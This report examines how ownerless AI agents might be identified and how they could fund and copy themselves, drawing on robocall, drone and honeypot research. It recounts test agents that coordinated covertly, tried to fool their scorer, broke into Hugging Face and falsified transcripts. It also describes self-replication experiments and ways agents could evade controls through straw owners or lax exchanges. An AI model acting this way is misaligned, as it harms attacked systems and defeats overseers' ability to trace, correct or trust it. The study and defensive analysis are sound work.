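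A signature is useful even when the grade is wrong, because it shows which company vouched for the call. This matters because a few companies are responsible for many of the illegal calls. According to the FCC, the telecom company ZipDX attributed 80% of the illegal calls it analysed to 25 carriers. The authorities can revoke a company's right to sign, and STI-GA (2026), the body that sets policy for signing certificates, reports that many companies lost or gained authorisation in 2025 because of FCC orders.

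In May 2026 the FCC proposed banning phone companies from accepting unsigned calls over internet-based links, so a missing signature would block a call rather than raise an alarm. It also proposed stricter checks on the companies that pass calls along, partly because companies it removes may set up new businesses to get back in.

### Drones and the police

American drones must generally broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes as a "digital license plate". It contains an identification number and the drone's position, height and speed. Depending on the equipment, it also gives the location of the operator or the take-off point. The requirement took effect for operators in September 2023, but the FAA planned to wait six months before enforcing it strictly.

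The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the police were using these signals. In its report *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024), Justice Department officials said they hoped Remote ID would help the FBI tell registered drones from unregistered ones that may have a criminal purpose. This reasoning closely resembles the argument for finding ownerless agents by their missing bindings.

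In practice, the police could do little with the signal. The state, local and tribal forces that the auditors contacted knew little about Remote ID. An officer with a suitable receiver could pick up a drone's number, but the owner's name was in an FAA database that the police could not search. The officer had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on cases such as drug smuggling. The agents typically replied within 48 hours.

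All seven law enforcement agencies that discussed this with GAO said it would significantly delay their response. The sample was small, and the audit describes the situation in early 2024. The FAA was then giving about 6,000 more of its staff access to the database and developing a faster connection for the police, but it had no completion date for the connection.

No government audit appears to have measured what share of drones broadcast as required. The law firm Rupprecht Law examined about 7,500 drones and found that 4,612 registered drones from four manufacturers, or 61.83% of the total, appeared not to comply. The sample was small compared with the American fleet, which the FAA put at about 2.4 million at the end of 2022. Several of the four manufacturers specialise in agricultural drones, so the result may be a poor guide to other kinds.

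*Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an ASSURE study sponsored by the FAA, used Remote ID receivers near airports and other aviation sites to record more than 5,000 flights between November 2023 and November 2024. Some drones flew above the usual 400-foot limit, and others flew close to airports. Flights were often too short for anyone to intervene, which makes an owner's name that takes two days to obtain even less useful.

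Every drone in that study was broadcasting, including those that flew too high. The receivers could not detect drones that sent no signal, so the study cannot show how many drones failed to comply or what share of them broke other rules.

Radar or cameras could find drones that don't broadcast their identity, but the law limits who may use some kinds of detection equipment. In a separate report on airports, GAO recommended that Congress amend the laws on drone detection.

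### What could do the job of radar for software

An observer can notice that something is silent only if they can detect it another way. A ship's hull reflects radar whether or not its transponder is on, so researchers could compare the ships in radar images with the ships that were transmitting. The drone researchers had only the broadcasts, so they could not notice a drone that sent none.

The observer must also know whether the rule applies. This is simple for phone calls, because the recipient's phone company handles each call and can check it for a signature, whether a person or a machine is calling. A website's operator, by contrast, often cannot tell which visitors are agents.

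For software, the closest equivalent to radar may be the records of cloud providers. A provider knows which machines are running because it supplies and charges for them. Suppose it rents out 10,000 machines, and 600 of them exchange messages with language models day and night. If customers have registered agents on 570 of these machines, the provider has 30 left to ask about.

Some of the 30 would probably run ordinary software, and others would run agents whose owners had forgotten to register them. The comparison would still give the provider a short list without relying on the agents to identify themselves. But each provider can see only its own machines, so none would see an agent on a home computer. Finding agents there would require other evidence, such as how they behave.

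### Where the comparison with ships fails

If the same ship appears to transmit from Peru and Ghana at the same moment, at least one of the signals is false. But agents can be copied, so when an agent's credential appears in two data centres at once, one agent may be an impostor, or both may be authorised copies working for the same owner.

Copying also makes agents harder to count. Building a ship takes months, so a satellite survey of a fishing fleet stays roughly accurate for some time. An agent might make a hundred copies in an afternoon, and a survey of agents taken that morning would miss them all.

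Software also has no location that outsiders can observe. Satellites can find ships by photographing the ocean one area at a time, but they cannot find agents this way. An agent runs on a physical computer, but a website it visits receives only an internet address, which may belong to a relay in another country. The agent can also move to another computer without crossing any space where someone might see it.

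Fishing vessels, drones and robocalls all have people behind them. Someone usually decides to switch off a vessel's transponder, and the threat of a fine, or of losing the ship, may persuade them to leave it on. The evidence from all three therefore applies more directly to people who hide their agents, such as the operator of MJ Rathbun, than to agents with no owner. The dead translator's agent may lack a valid binding because nobody is left to renew it, and the threat of a fine would not get it renewed.

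## Detecting ownerless agents by how they behave

The dead translator's agent will not report its owner's death, but it leaves traces wherever it works. Websites record its clicks, the model provider receives its prompts, the cloud provider supplies its server, and a bank or blockchain carries its payments. Most of these traces can show that an agent is at work, but hardly any can show that nobody is responsible for it.

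### Decoy servers

A server with obvious weaknesses and no real users attracts mostly intruders, so security researchers set up such decoys, called honeypots, to study them. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, adapted the idea to AI agents. Their group, Palisade Research, ran decoys at ten internet addresses for about three months and tested visitors in two ways:

1. The server's messages contained instructions addressed to a language model, such as a request to type an unusual command. An ordinary attack script would ignore them, but an agent might obey.
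2. The researchers timed the replies. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, whereas people need several seconds to read and type.

Neither test is enough alone. Most ordinary scripts also replied within 1.7 seconds, and a curious person can follow a planted instruction.

Among 8,130,731 hacking attempts, the decoys identified eight possible agents. One obeyed the planted instructions with a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds to reply, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents ignored the planted instructions. Newer models are also better at rejecting such instructions.

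Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys for *Say Shibboleth* that offer something an intruder wants, but only after the visitor does something revealing. This doesn't depend on the visitor obeying a planted instruction. One decoy, for example, withholds credentials until the visitor has written a note explaining a change to the system. Language models differ in their wording, layout and the details they include, so software can compare the note with samples from known models.

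With 15 candidate models, the method named the right one 90% to 92% of the time on two decoys, compared with about 7% for guessing. In a separate test with four kinds of scaffolding (the software around the model), it identified the right kind in 92% of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names no longer helped identify them, but their writing still did. However, the writing test would misidentify an unfamiliar model because it picks the closest match among the models it already knows.

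Knowing an agent's model does little to identify its owner, because thousands of people may run the same model with the same scaffolding. The translator's agent would probably never encounter a decoy anyway, since it has no reason to break into a server.

### Challenges and fingerprints on ordinary websites

Honest agents visit ordinary websites alongside people and simple programs. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose a reverse CAPTCHA, which a language model should pass and a simple script should fail. The website fills a long report with randomly chosen names and figures and asks a question about it. Eight language models achieved 96.5% accuracy on 100 such challenges, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments by which model providers usually charge).

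This test could expose a script that borrows a registered agent's identity, a possibility Xu and Li point out. It doesn't help detect an agent posing as a person, because that agent can decline to take the test.

Without asking visitors anything, websites can also record how they type, scroll and move the mouse, and collect a browser fingerprint, meaning details such as screen size, fonts and software version. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven web agents in 1,000 trials each, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. For comparison, 56 students provided 546 sessions of the same tasks.

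The agents' pointers jumped straight to each target, while the students' moved across the screen. The agents also pasted text, or typed it much faster and more evenly than the students. Wang and colleagues trained software to tell the seven agents and the students apart. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine the share of identifications that are right with the share of cases found, where 1 is a perfect score.

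| Evidence | Score on familiar tasks | Score on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Even the perfect score leaves room for many false alarms. Wang and colleagues kept a fifth of their data for testing, or about 109 human sessions. By the usual rule of thumb, zero mistakes in 109 sessions is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3/109, or about 2.7%. At that rate, the detector would misclassify nearly 25,000 of the 900,000 human visitors in the earlier website example as agents. The students also came from a single university, and people who are older or use assistive technology may move around a page differently.

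Xu and Li tested a similar method on shopping tasks left out of training. It sorted people, simple bots and agents with 95.8% accuracy on average, but only twelve people took part.

Websites' existing defences did much worse. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of Wang and colleagues' seven agents, and that one appears in Cloudflare's public list of bots. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six web agents on sites with various defences. OpenClaw got past every defence, as did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models tested.

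Yet Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish all six agents from people, and from one another, by combining fingerprints of the network connection and the browser. Their data covered 1,383 visits by agents, simpler tools and people, although the human visits came from only two computers. Modes meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot, because they left the browser's details inconsistent. This advantage may not last, since Wang and colleagues expect future agents to imitate people better.

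Other experiments identify agents in more detail, but not their owners. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) fully identified six agents by product name in controlled tests. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model behind a web agent from the order and timing of its actions. Neither method could distinguish a working translator's agent from a dead translator's agent if both ran the same software.

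### What model providers can monitor

A model provider can recognise an agent and also judge what it is doing. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, which it offers to customers, on records of the attack. In preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own product on a case it already understood, and it gave no false-alarm rate.

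Hugging Face ran into a false alarm of this kind during the same incident. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers instead.

Monitors like these look for dangerous behavior, which an ownerless agent may never show. The translator's agent sends harmless prompts about grammar and invoices. Its model provider might notice that no person has logged in to the account for months, but this is weak evidence that the agent has no owner, because many businesses set up an automated account and leave it alone.

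### Servers that rent more servers

A self-copying agent would keep renting new machines, and a cloud provider could notice this, especially if no person ever logged in. But companies also use software that rents extra machines when traffic rises and gives them up at night. Nobody appears to have published error rates for telling the two apart.

Speed matters here as much as accuracy. Qu and colleagues express the condition for a self-copying agent's survival as an inequality:

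rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns

A detector that eventually finds every copy of an agent can still fail to stop it from spreading if detection is too slow. Suppose ten copies are running, and each starts another every five days on average. If providers take an average of ten days to find and shut down a copy, there will be about 200 copies after a month. If they take four days, there will be only about two.

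An agent could also spread its copies over four providers and look like four small businesses.

### Payments and the absence of an owner

Payments may be the best evidence of whether a person benefits from an agent. A bank can examine its customers' accounts, and anyone can follow transfers between wallets on most public blockchains, though usually without learning who owns the wallets. An agent that earns money for nobody might spend its income only on models, servers and transaction fees. If an agent regularly sent its surplus to another wallet, as in one of the arrangements Qu and colleagues describe, somebody would probably be collecting a share.

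These patterns can mislead. An agent may look ownerless because its owner has let the earnings build up for years, or it may look owned when it is only moving savings between its own wallets.

An agent may also have no owner if nobody logs in, changes its instructions, withdraws money or answers messages meant for the owner. No single company can check all of these signs. For days, outsiders saw no sign that anyone was supervising the agent MJ Rathbun, although its operator was sending it short messages.

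The laboratory experiments cannot help with this part of the problem because the researchers who ran the agents owned them. Nobody has confirmed examples of ownerless agents, which software would need in order to learn to recognise them.

### How investigators traced the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face case shows how much investigators can learn from an agent's behaviour when its owner exists but is unknown. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they could all reach an internal store of software packages.

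Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents turned this store into a message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, appeared in August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

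Many of these agents had been stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. The agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and some guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) at first said the aim was to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

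OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. On 27 June its monitoring software detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff linked the scanning to the test and to the improvised message board, but those on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

On 5 July, after the store had crashed, another alert led staff to evidence that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day the agents started a new board. The monitoring had worked both times, but the incident responders did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

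The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed because the language models it uses to sort its security records picked up several signals that together pointed to an intrusion. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. It did not know which model the agents used or who owned them.

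The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruder was its own. On 19 July, its monitoring software raised another alert, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's research systems.

While investigating that alert on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible.

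These accounts are limited because OpenAI was investigating itself, and Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on its premises and did not check its report. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, but they show that identifying agents from logs alone could be unreliable.

Hadfield and colleagues cite the case to argue for registered identifiers, since later attacks may be harder to trace. If each agent had carried a binding to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have looked up the owner in the registry by 16 July. OpenAI might then have stopped the tests before agents attacked its own systems on 19 July.

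However, the agents would probably not have shown a binding. OpenAI never meant them to reach the internet, so it had no reason to give them one, and they entered Hugging Face with other people's credentials. Hugging Face might have stopped them by requiring a binding from every program that uploads data, unless they had found somebody else's binding as easily as they found the credentials. Keys locked in hardware would have made it harder for them to get one.

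The investigation also depended heavily on the owner. OpenAI had its own alerts, the agents' stored files and staff to examine them, and it came forward when the evidence matched. If nobody had owned the agents, Hugging Face would have had only its own evidence.

### Five kinds of agent compared

The table is based on the assumption that businesses must check for a binding before they deal with an agent. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has tried both methods on the same agents.

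| Agent | Does a binding check catch it? | Does its behaviour give it away? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | Only once the binding expires or someone revokes it | As an agent, yes; a long absence of logins or withdrawals hints at a missing owner | It passes as owned, or an inattentive owner's agent looks abandoned |
| Released | Yes, unless its maker or a straw owner registered it | As an agent, often; paying its own costs and copying itself are further hints | It looks like an automated business |
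| Escaped | Yes, unless it took a usable key with it | Often, if it breaks into systems or copies itself; less so if it rents computers and works quietly | Investigators blame a human intruder or assume that the owner still controls it |
| Anonymously owned | Yes, because it cannot prove who answers for it | As an agent, yes; payments may lead to the owner | Investigators conclude that it has no owner |
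| Owned but disobedient | No, if it shows its binding, though the binding helps to trace it | Often, because monitors look for harmful conduct | Outsiders think it is ownerless, or staff dismiss the alert |

For a well-behaved abandoned agent, an expiry date on its binding would do more than better monitoring of its conduct.

### Using behaviour and bindings together

The two methods make up for some of each other's gaps. Behaviour can show that a visitor is an agent even if it claims to be a person, and a binding check can then establish whether anyone answers for it. A website could combine them like this:

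1. It uses behaviour and browser fingerprints to pick out visitors that are probably agents.
2. It asks those visitors for an owner binding.
3. It serves the agents that have one and continues to monitor what they do.
4. It asks the others for evidence that they are people, and refuses them high-stakes services if they have none.

The website in the earlier example has 900,000 people, 99,990 owned agents and 10 ownerless ones. Of the owned agents, 99.99% have a binding, and none of the ownerless ones do. If the behavioural test catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, about 9,000 people would fail the binding check, along with nine or ten owned agents and nine or ten ownerless ones. Roughly one in 950 of those who fail would be an ownerless agent, compared with one in 90,000 if the website could not tell agents from people.

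If the behavioural test wrongly flagged only 0.01% of people, the share would rise to about one in 11. The result therefore depends mostly on the false-alarm rate among people, which experiments with 12 or 56 volunteers cannot measure precisely enough. The website would also have to record how all 900,000 people type and move their mice to find ten agents.

Signs of a missing owner could shorten the list further. In the earlier example of a million agents at 99.9% coverage, 1,000 owned agents and six ownerless ones lacked a binding. Suppose investigators could also check whether a person had logged in or withdrawn money in the past 90 days. If 5% of the owned agents and all six ownerless ones showed no such activity, 56 agents would remain, and the ownerless share would rise from 0.6% to about 11%.

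That estimate is probably too high, because an owner who forgets to register an agent may also forget to check on it. If nobody had checked on 20% of the unregistered owned agents, only about 3% of the remaining agents would be ownerless.

An owner's inactivity could also help detect ownerless agents that still hold a valid binding. Suppose a credential lasts a year, but the registry asks for a new face scan after a month without any sign of the owner. The scan would take a living owner a minute. If the owner had died, the agent could lose its binding up to eleven months before the credential expired. This would avoid some of the missed renewals that short-lived credentials cause. However, the registry would have to learn when owners use their agents, which many owners would rather keep private.

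Behaviour might also reveal that a different agent is using a binding. If a registered agent suddenly started writing like another model, somebody might have copied or sold its credential. But the owner might also have changed models, as MJ Rathbun's operator often did, so it would be sensible to ask the owner to confirm the binding before revoking it.

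## How an ownerless agent gets money and computing power

An ownerless agent can run for a while on what its owner left behind, such as a prepaid server. After that, it must either steal computing power by breaking into somebody else's machine or buy it by renting a machine or paying to use a model.

An agent can buy or steal what it needs, but only buying involves a seller who could ask who owns it. The same agent can do both. For example, it might steal cryptocurrency and then rent a server with it, in which case the cloud provider could still ask for an owner. An agent can also turn stolen computing power into money. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, mention an agent under development at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

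### Taking a machine

Palisade Research, the group behind the decoy servers, tested whether agents could break into a machine and copy a model onto it. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) published the results in May in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They counted a run as a success if the copy started up and answered requests.

The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model instead, because they cannot copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' computers.

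| Model | What it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 runs | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | A Qwen model | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 0 of 47 | 0% |
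| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 12 of 36 | 33% |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and Qwen3.6-27B in 11 of 59.

Most of the progress between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but usually failed to move the model there and start it. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and got the model moved and started in 29 of them.

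In a separate trial, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next copy spread to India. The chain covered four machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

The targets were deliberately easy. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the instructions named the machine to attack. Each also had a graphics chip (GPU) large enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers with such a chip that an agent can reach and break into, but they did not test this.

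Each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure cited in the paper. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become almost 17 million in a day. Vulnerable machines would run out long before that, so their supply would limit the spread more than copying speed would.

The experiment also measured the agents' ability rather than their inclination, since they were following instructions. The AI Security Institute has seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously, although success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The lack of spontaneous attempts is less reassuring for released agents, because whoever releases an agent can tell it to spread.

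Earlier tests covered parts of the same problem. In 2025, Pan and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target. RepliBench, published the same year, split replication into smaller tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks with ten tries at each. Zhang and colleagues, also in 2025, found that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves under pressure in their work. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) added a test in which a model faces repeated threats of termination.

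### The break-even condition

An agent that buys its computing power has to keep paying for it. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding if it meets this condition:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Both sides cover the same period, such as a week. Model use means running the agent's language model, or paying another company to run it. Tools are outside services such as paid search. Hosting covers servers and storage, and transaction fees are the cost of moving cryptocurrency. The last term is money spent on work that the agent has to repeat or abandon.

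Suppose an agent runs Qwen3.6-27B on one H100, a common data-centre GPU. The last machine in Palisade's chain also had an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, or about $460 for a week of continuous use. The other costs in this table are invented.

| Weekly cost | Amount |
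|---|---|
| Model use (one rented H100) | $460 |
| Tools | $40 |
| Hosting (storage and a small server) | $10 |
| Transaction fees | $10 |
| Failed attempts | $80 |
| Total | $600 |

At $200 a job, the agent would need three jobs a week to break even. At the median advertised price for an H100, which was higher at $3.53 an hour, the weekly total would be about $733 and the agent would need four jobs.

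Older chips cost less. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed an A100 at $0.534 an hour on 14 November, or about $90 a week. If that chip had enough memory for the model, the agent's total would drop to about $230. But this was the cheapest listing on one marketplace, and its price had almost doubled in a week.

An agent with savings can run at a loss for a long time. If it spends $600 a week and earns $400, a wallet containing $10,000 will last 50 weeks.

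An agent can earn far more than it costs to run and still stop running if it doesn't control the money. The dead translator's agent brings in €1,400 a week from two jobs a day, which is probably many times its running costs. But her clients pay into her bank account, and the agent's server bill is charged to a card that it cannot renew.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

Qu and colleagues cited a 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index as evidence that agents struggle to support themselves, but that score has quickly become outdated since October 2025.

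*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had completed, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The median project had cost $200 and taken 11.5 hours. A few large projects raised the average cost to about $633.

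The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best score by mid-2026 was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

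The next table converts these scores into expected pay, assuming that the agent receives the professional's full price when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, and that it succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects.

| Best score | Expected pay per attempt, median project ($200) | Expected pay per attempt, average price ($633) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | $5 | $16 |
| 15.8% (mid-2026) | $32 | $100 |
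| 41.3% (November 2026) | $83 | $261 |

In October 2025, an agent that spent more than $5 on a typical project could expect to lose money. By November 2026, that limit had risen to $83, so the economic obstacle that Qu and colleagues described is now much smaller.

### Why a finished project may still lose money

The agent also pays for failed attempts, so its profit depends on the cost of every attempt. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. At the full $150, Fable 5 would have lost money even at the average price, because the expected payment was only $100. However, most projects were meant to finish below the caps.

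Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a different set of tests. The agent would expect to make about $56 on a median freelance project if completing it cost the same, but to lose about $67 if it cost $150. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive tests yet measure revenue and cost together.

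A high score is also weak evidence that an agent could find the work. The Remote Labor Index gives each agent a project with a complete brief, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with a client. A freelancer has to win the job, ask what the client meant, make changes and get paid. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point about this test and two others in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs.

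The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* An agent does not have to meet that standard to cover its server bill, but clients who reject more than half of its work may not come back.

An agent could protect its reputation by sending only its good work, if it could tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for this kind of assessment and found that it accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators accepted 8.3%.

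Relying on Fable 5.2 makes an agent easier to shut down, because Anthropic could cut off its access. The agent could instead run Qwen3.6-27B on any suitable machine, but it might earn less with a much smaller model.

Other kinds of work might suit a cheap model better. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week and earned about $200, or about ten cents a post. That would not cover the $600 in the earlier example, but if the agent had few other expenses, it would just cover MiniMax M2.5, which reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week.

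### Wallets and machine payments

An agent cannot open an ordinary bank account in its own name because it is not a legal person, but it can use a cryptocurrency wallet, which nobody has to approve. The wallet consists of a public address, which can receive money, and a private key, which authorises payments. Any program that has the key can spend the money.

Setting up an ownerless agent takes little skill. Coinbase's AgentKit gives agents tools for managing wallets, and ElizaOS lets people create agents that trade in cryptocurrency, according to Marino and Juels. Some services that provide language models, including OpenRouter, already accept cryptocurrency, as do some cloud services.

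An open standard called x402 lets websites charge agents directly. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers reserved for payments decades ago. A purchase works like this:

1. The agent asks a website for some data or a service.
2. The website replies with a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment and repeats its request. It usually pays in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar.
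4. The website checks the payment and supplies what the agent asked for.

These steps show that the agent can pay, but not that anyone authorised it to. AP2, the standard in the example of the walking boots, requires a user's signed approval. An ownerless agent could use AP2 only with a stolen or fraudulent approval, or an unexpired one signed by its former owner.

Earning cryptocurrency may be harder than spending it. Allen and colleagues find that cryptocurrency is still not widely used for payments, although they think it could suit agents because its fees are low and it avoids financial systems built around human owners. A business that hires a translator usually expects to pay by card or bank transfer, so an agent selling translations needs either clients willing to use cryptocurrency or a company that will exchange its earnings. Such companies often have to check who their customers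 are.

Companies can sometimes stop an agent from spending the money in its wallet. The issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze them. If the wallet is custodial, meaning a company holds the private key, that company can also block payments. Marino and Juels warn that an agent could learn to avoid these controls, for instance by choosing exchanges with lax rules.

Mistakes are also expensive, because most cryptocurrency payments are irreversible. An OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000. A bank might have stopped or reversed such payments. One such loss could permanently shut down an agent that has no owner to top up its wallet.

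### Hiring people

An agent may need physical tasks done that it can't do itself. Qu and colleagues describe RentAHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for such tasks. An agent could pay somebody to collect a parcel, photograph a building or install a computer in a spare room.

The worker might never learn that no person is behind the job. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, can hold the payment and release it automatically once it receives confirmation that the work is done. The worker then has to trust the program and the source of that confirmation, but not the agent.

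An agent could also hire people to get what it cannot get honestly. A person might open an account for it, rent a server under their own name or pass a face scan as a straw owner. Paying a straw owner €50 a month would add little to the costs of an agent that already spends $600 a week, so price alone would not deter it.

These workers are also counterparties, and they or the platform could ask for an owner binding before accepting a job. Many probably would not bother for a one-off errand. Doing a job for the agent would not make a worker its owner, though the worker might be liable for their own part in a crime.

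Qu and colleagues fear that agents could become large-scale employers and use human labour to sustain themselves. They also imagine an agent that recruits people to distribute drugs. These scenarios are speculative, but they illustrate how an agent without a body could still get physical work done by recruiting people.

### The race between copying and removal

An agent that earns more than it spends can save up for a second machine. As before, its copies multiply only if they appear faster than others shut them down. If both rates stay constant, a simple formula gives their number:

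number of copies after t days = starting number × e^((b − d) × t)

b is the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and d is the share of copies that others remove per day. Suppose b is 0.10, so each copy makes one new copy every ten days. The table starts with 100 copies, and all its rates are invented.

| Removed per day | Average life of a copy | What happens to the total | Copies after 90 days |
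|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 days | Doubles in about 14 days | about 9,000 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 days | Doubles in about 35 days | about 600 |
| 0.10 | 10 days | Stays level on average | about 100 |
| 0.12 | 8.3 days | Halves in about 35 days | about 17 |

Chance also matters when there are only a few copies. At the first row's rates, a single copy and all its descendants have a 50% chance of dying out, because somebody may shut the first copy down before it has copied itself. If each copy's fate is independent and b is greater than d, the chance of dying out is (d / b) raised to the power of the starting number of copies. With ten copies, it falls to about 0.1%, so finding the first copy is far more useful than finding the hundredth.

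In practice, the copies may all fail together. If they share a wallet, one theft or freeze could leave them all without money. If they all depend on one company's model, that company could cut them all off at the same time. An agent could reduce these risks by using several wallets and models from several companies, but it would then have more accounts to open and more code to maintain.

The copying rate also depends on profit. Suppose a new copy needs $500 to cover its first rental and a small reserve, and each existing copy saves $50 a day. Each copy can then pay for a new one every ten days, which gives the rate of 0.10 in the table. If competition halves the savings to $25 a day, the rate falls to 0.05. The number of copies would then stop growing at the removal rate in the first row, even without better detection.

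### Would costs and competition keep them few?

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that running costs are the only limit on copying built into AI itself. A language model needs a lot of computing power every time it runs, whereas ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy and run. He expects agents to compete so hard for online gig work that their pay will be only enough for "subsistence".

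If he is right, most self-funding agents would have little money left over for copies of themselves, and they would be vulnerable to price rises. An agent that just broke even in early November by renting the cheapest A100 could not have covered the rent a week later, when the listed price had nearly doubled. It might find another machine, but it would be competing with every other agent looking for one.

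Owned agents would make it harder for ownerless agents to compete. An owner can lend its agent money during a bad month, open bank accounts and sign contracts that a court will enforce. Large companies can also rent computing power more cheaply than a single agent can.

But an ownerless agent has the advantage of not having to pay an owner. Suppose a job costs any agent $50 to complete, and owners want at least $20 in profit. Owned agents will charge at least $70, while an ownerless agent can charge $51 and survive. If ownerless agents had costs similar to those of owned agents, low prices might drive owners out of the market before they drove out ownerless agents.

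Agents that cannot earn enough from legal work to keep running might turn to crime. Ball expects many to do this because crime sometimes pays better, and Qu and colleagues warn that even an agent built for honest work could drift towards crime. If agents do turn to crime, competition for freelance jobs would reduce the number of honest ownerless agents more than the total number of ownerless agents.

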